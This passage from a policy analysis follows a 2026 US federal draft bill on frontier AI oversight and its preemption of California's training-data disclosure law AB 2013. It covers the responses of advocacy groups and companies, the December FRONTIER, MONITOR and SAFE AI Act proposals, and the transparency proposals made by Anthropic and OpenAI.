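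The opposing argument is that nearly all the required information is about development. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who works on severe AI risks, expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not avoid a federal rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of certain meat. He concludes that AB 2013 would "almost certainly" fall.

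The comparison is imperfect because the sales ban in *Harris* in effect required slaughterhouses to change their practices, while AB 2013 lets developers keep training on the same data if they describe it. California would therefore have had a respectable case, but it would probably still have lost, because the draft's stated purpose is to give the federal government oversight of model development and one of its two authors had said that AB 2013 was a target.

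SB 53 would have been easier to strike down because the draft's definition of development expressly includes evaluating, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds, which is close to SB 53's main subject. The definition does not mention collecting data or publishing information about it.

Trahan's office objected that AB 2013 applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies, and said the draft would "concentrate transparency reporting at the frontier level". This is a reason to exempt small developers, but it does not explain why OpenAI or Google should stop publishing a training-data summary. The sponsors could have added one to the report the draft already required for each frontier model.

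The preemption clause and the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. California could presumably then have enforced AB 2013 again, but developers would have released several generations of models in the meantime.

### How each side responded

Harm-focused groups rejected the exchange. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "trades away" state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union said their answer was a "hard no". J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the government would have the staff to enforce the new duties, which would otherwise be "just words on paper". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI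 regulation bill* (2026) collects these statements.

Frontier-risk groups would have gained the most from the draft, but those quoted in the press opposed it too. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and favored the audits. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

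Bullock was more open to a deal. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative" as written. He would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on catastrophic risk with stronger federal rules on the same subject. He called this "a very reasonable compromise" and predicted that most of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral. AB 2013 would survive such a deal because it does not address catastrophic risk.

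These statements are good evidence that prominent frontier-risk advocates turned down disclosure requirements they favored when these came with broad preemption. They are weaker evidence of the advocates' views on training-data disclosure. Carson and Steinhauser did not mention AB 2013 in their reported statements. Bullock listed it among the laws the draft would block, but he thought the loss of future state laws was "by far the more important issue". Nobody asked these groups whether they would accept a draft that blocked only AB 2013, and none of them said.

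The available record contains no statement from a rights-holder group on the draft. Trahan's office said copyright law would remain in force. Authors could therefore still sue, but copyright law remaining in force would not help them find out whether they had grounds to.

Technology companies praised the draft, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. NetChoice, a trade group, supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that it said could expose trade secrets. Its reported objections did not include the publication of safety frameworks.

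### From the draft to the December bills

The sponsors revised their plan within seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how they introduced the draft's frontier-oversight core on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. Training data is not one of those subjects. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, one of the supporters quoted by Capitol Releases, said the bill showed that Congress could "move fast and still get this right". He favors a competitive market of independent verifiers.

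The House moved more slowly. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. A day earlier, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) had announced an appeal for faster action. Beyer's bill covers both training data and risk, and his joint appeal with Trahan suggests he did not see her narrower bill as a threat to it.

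By early December there were three leading proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law.

| Proposal | How the government would learn about models | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised (Trahan) | Federal evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Federal evaluations, and an approval process that developers must complete before releasing an advanced model | The approval requirement itself |
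| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their main provisions would give information to that regulator. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also required developers to produce model cards and risk-management frameworks, which would help outside readers if the companies had to publish them. None of the bills' reported provisions would require developers to disclose training data, though evaluators working inside a company might well see some of it.

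As in the EU, confidential review would depend on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that under another blueprint for federal rules, CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, almost seven times its current $15 million.

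The biggest change since June is that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. AB 2013 would probably survive under all of them, because they don't require developers to describe training data and any state law that does is stronger. So by December the leading bills no longer included the trade that advocates had objected to in June. The advocates' opposition may have helped, as may that of Republicans such as Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter".

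### What developers have proposed

In July 2025 Anthropic published an outline for a transparency law. It would apply only to the largest developers, with suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. These companies would have to publish a system card with each major release and a framework for handling severe risks, such as biological weapons and models that act against their developers' intentions. Lying about following the framework would be illegal. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued against the ten-year moratorium in *The New York Times*, but wrote that a federal transparency standard could later supersede state laws.

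OpenAI asked for preemption sooner and offered less in return. In March 2025 it proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. In the same submission it asked the government to protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted material. That August it urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with federal authorities. A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

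Neither company's proposals included provenance, results for different demographic groups or data workers' pay. Anthropic's omission fits the purpose of its outline, which the company limited to severe risks and which mostly described what it already published. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI sought to secure the right to use training data but proposed no duty to reveal what it had used.

The June draft resembled these proposals in what developers would publish and in what it left out, but its audits and daily fines went well beyond them. The available record does not show who suggested blocking AB 2013, the training-data law. Developers had asked Congress for one national rule to replace the states' laws, while no frontier-risk group is on record as asking Congress to block AB 2013.
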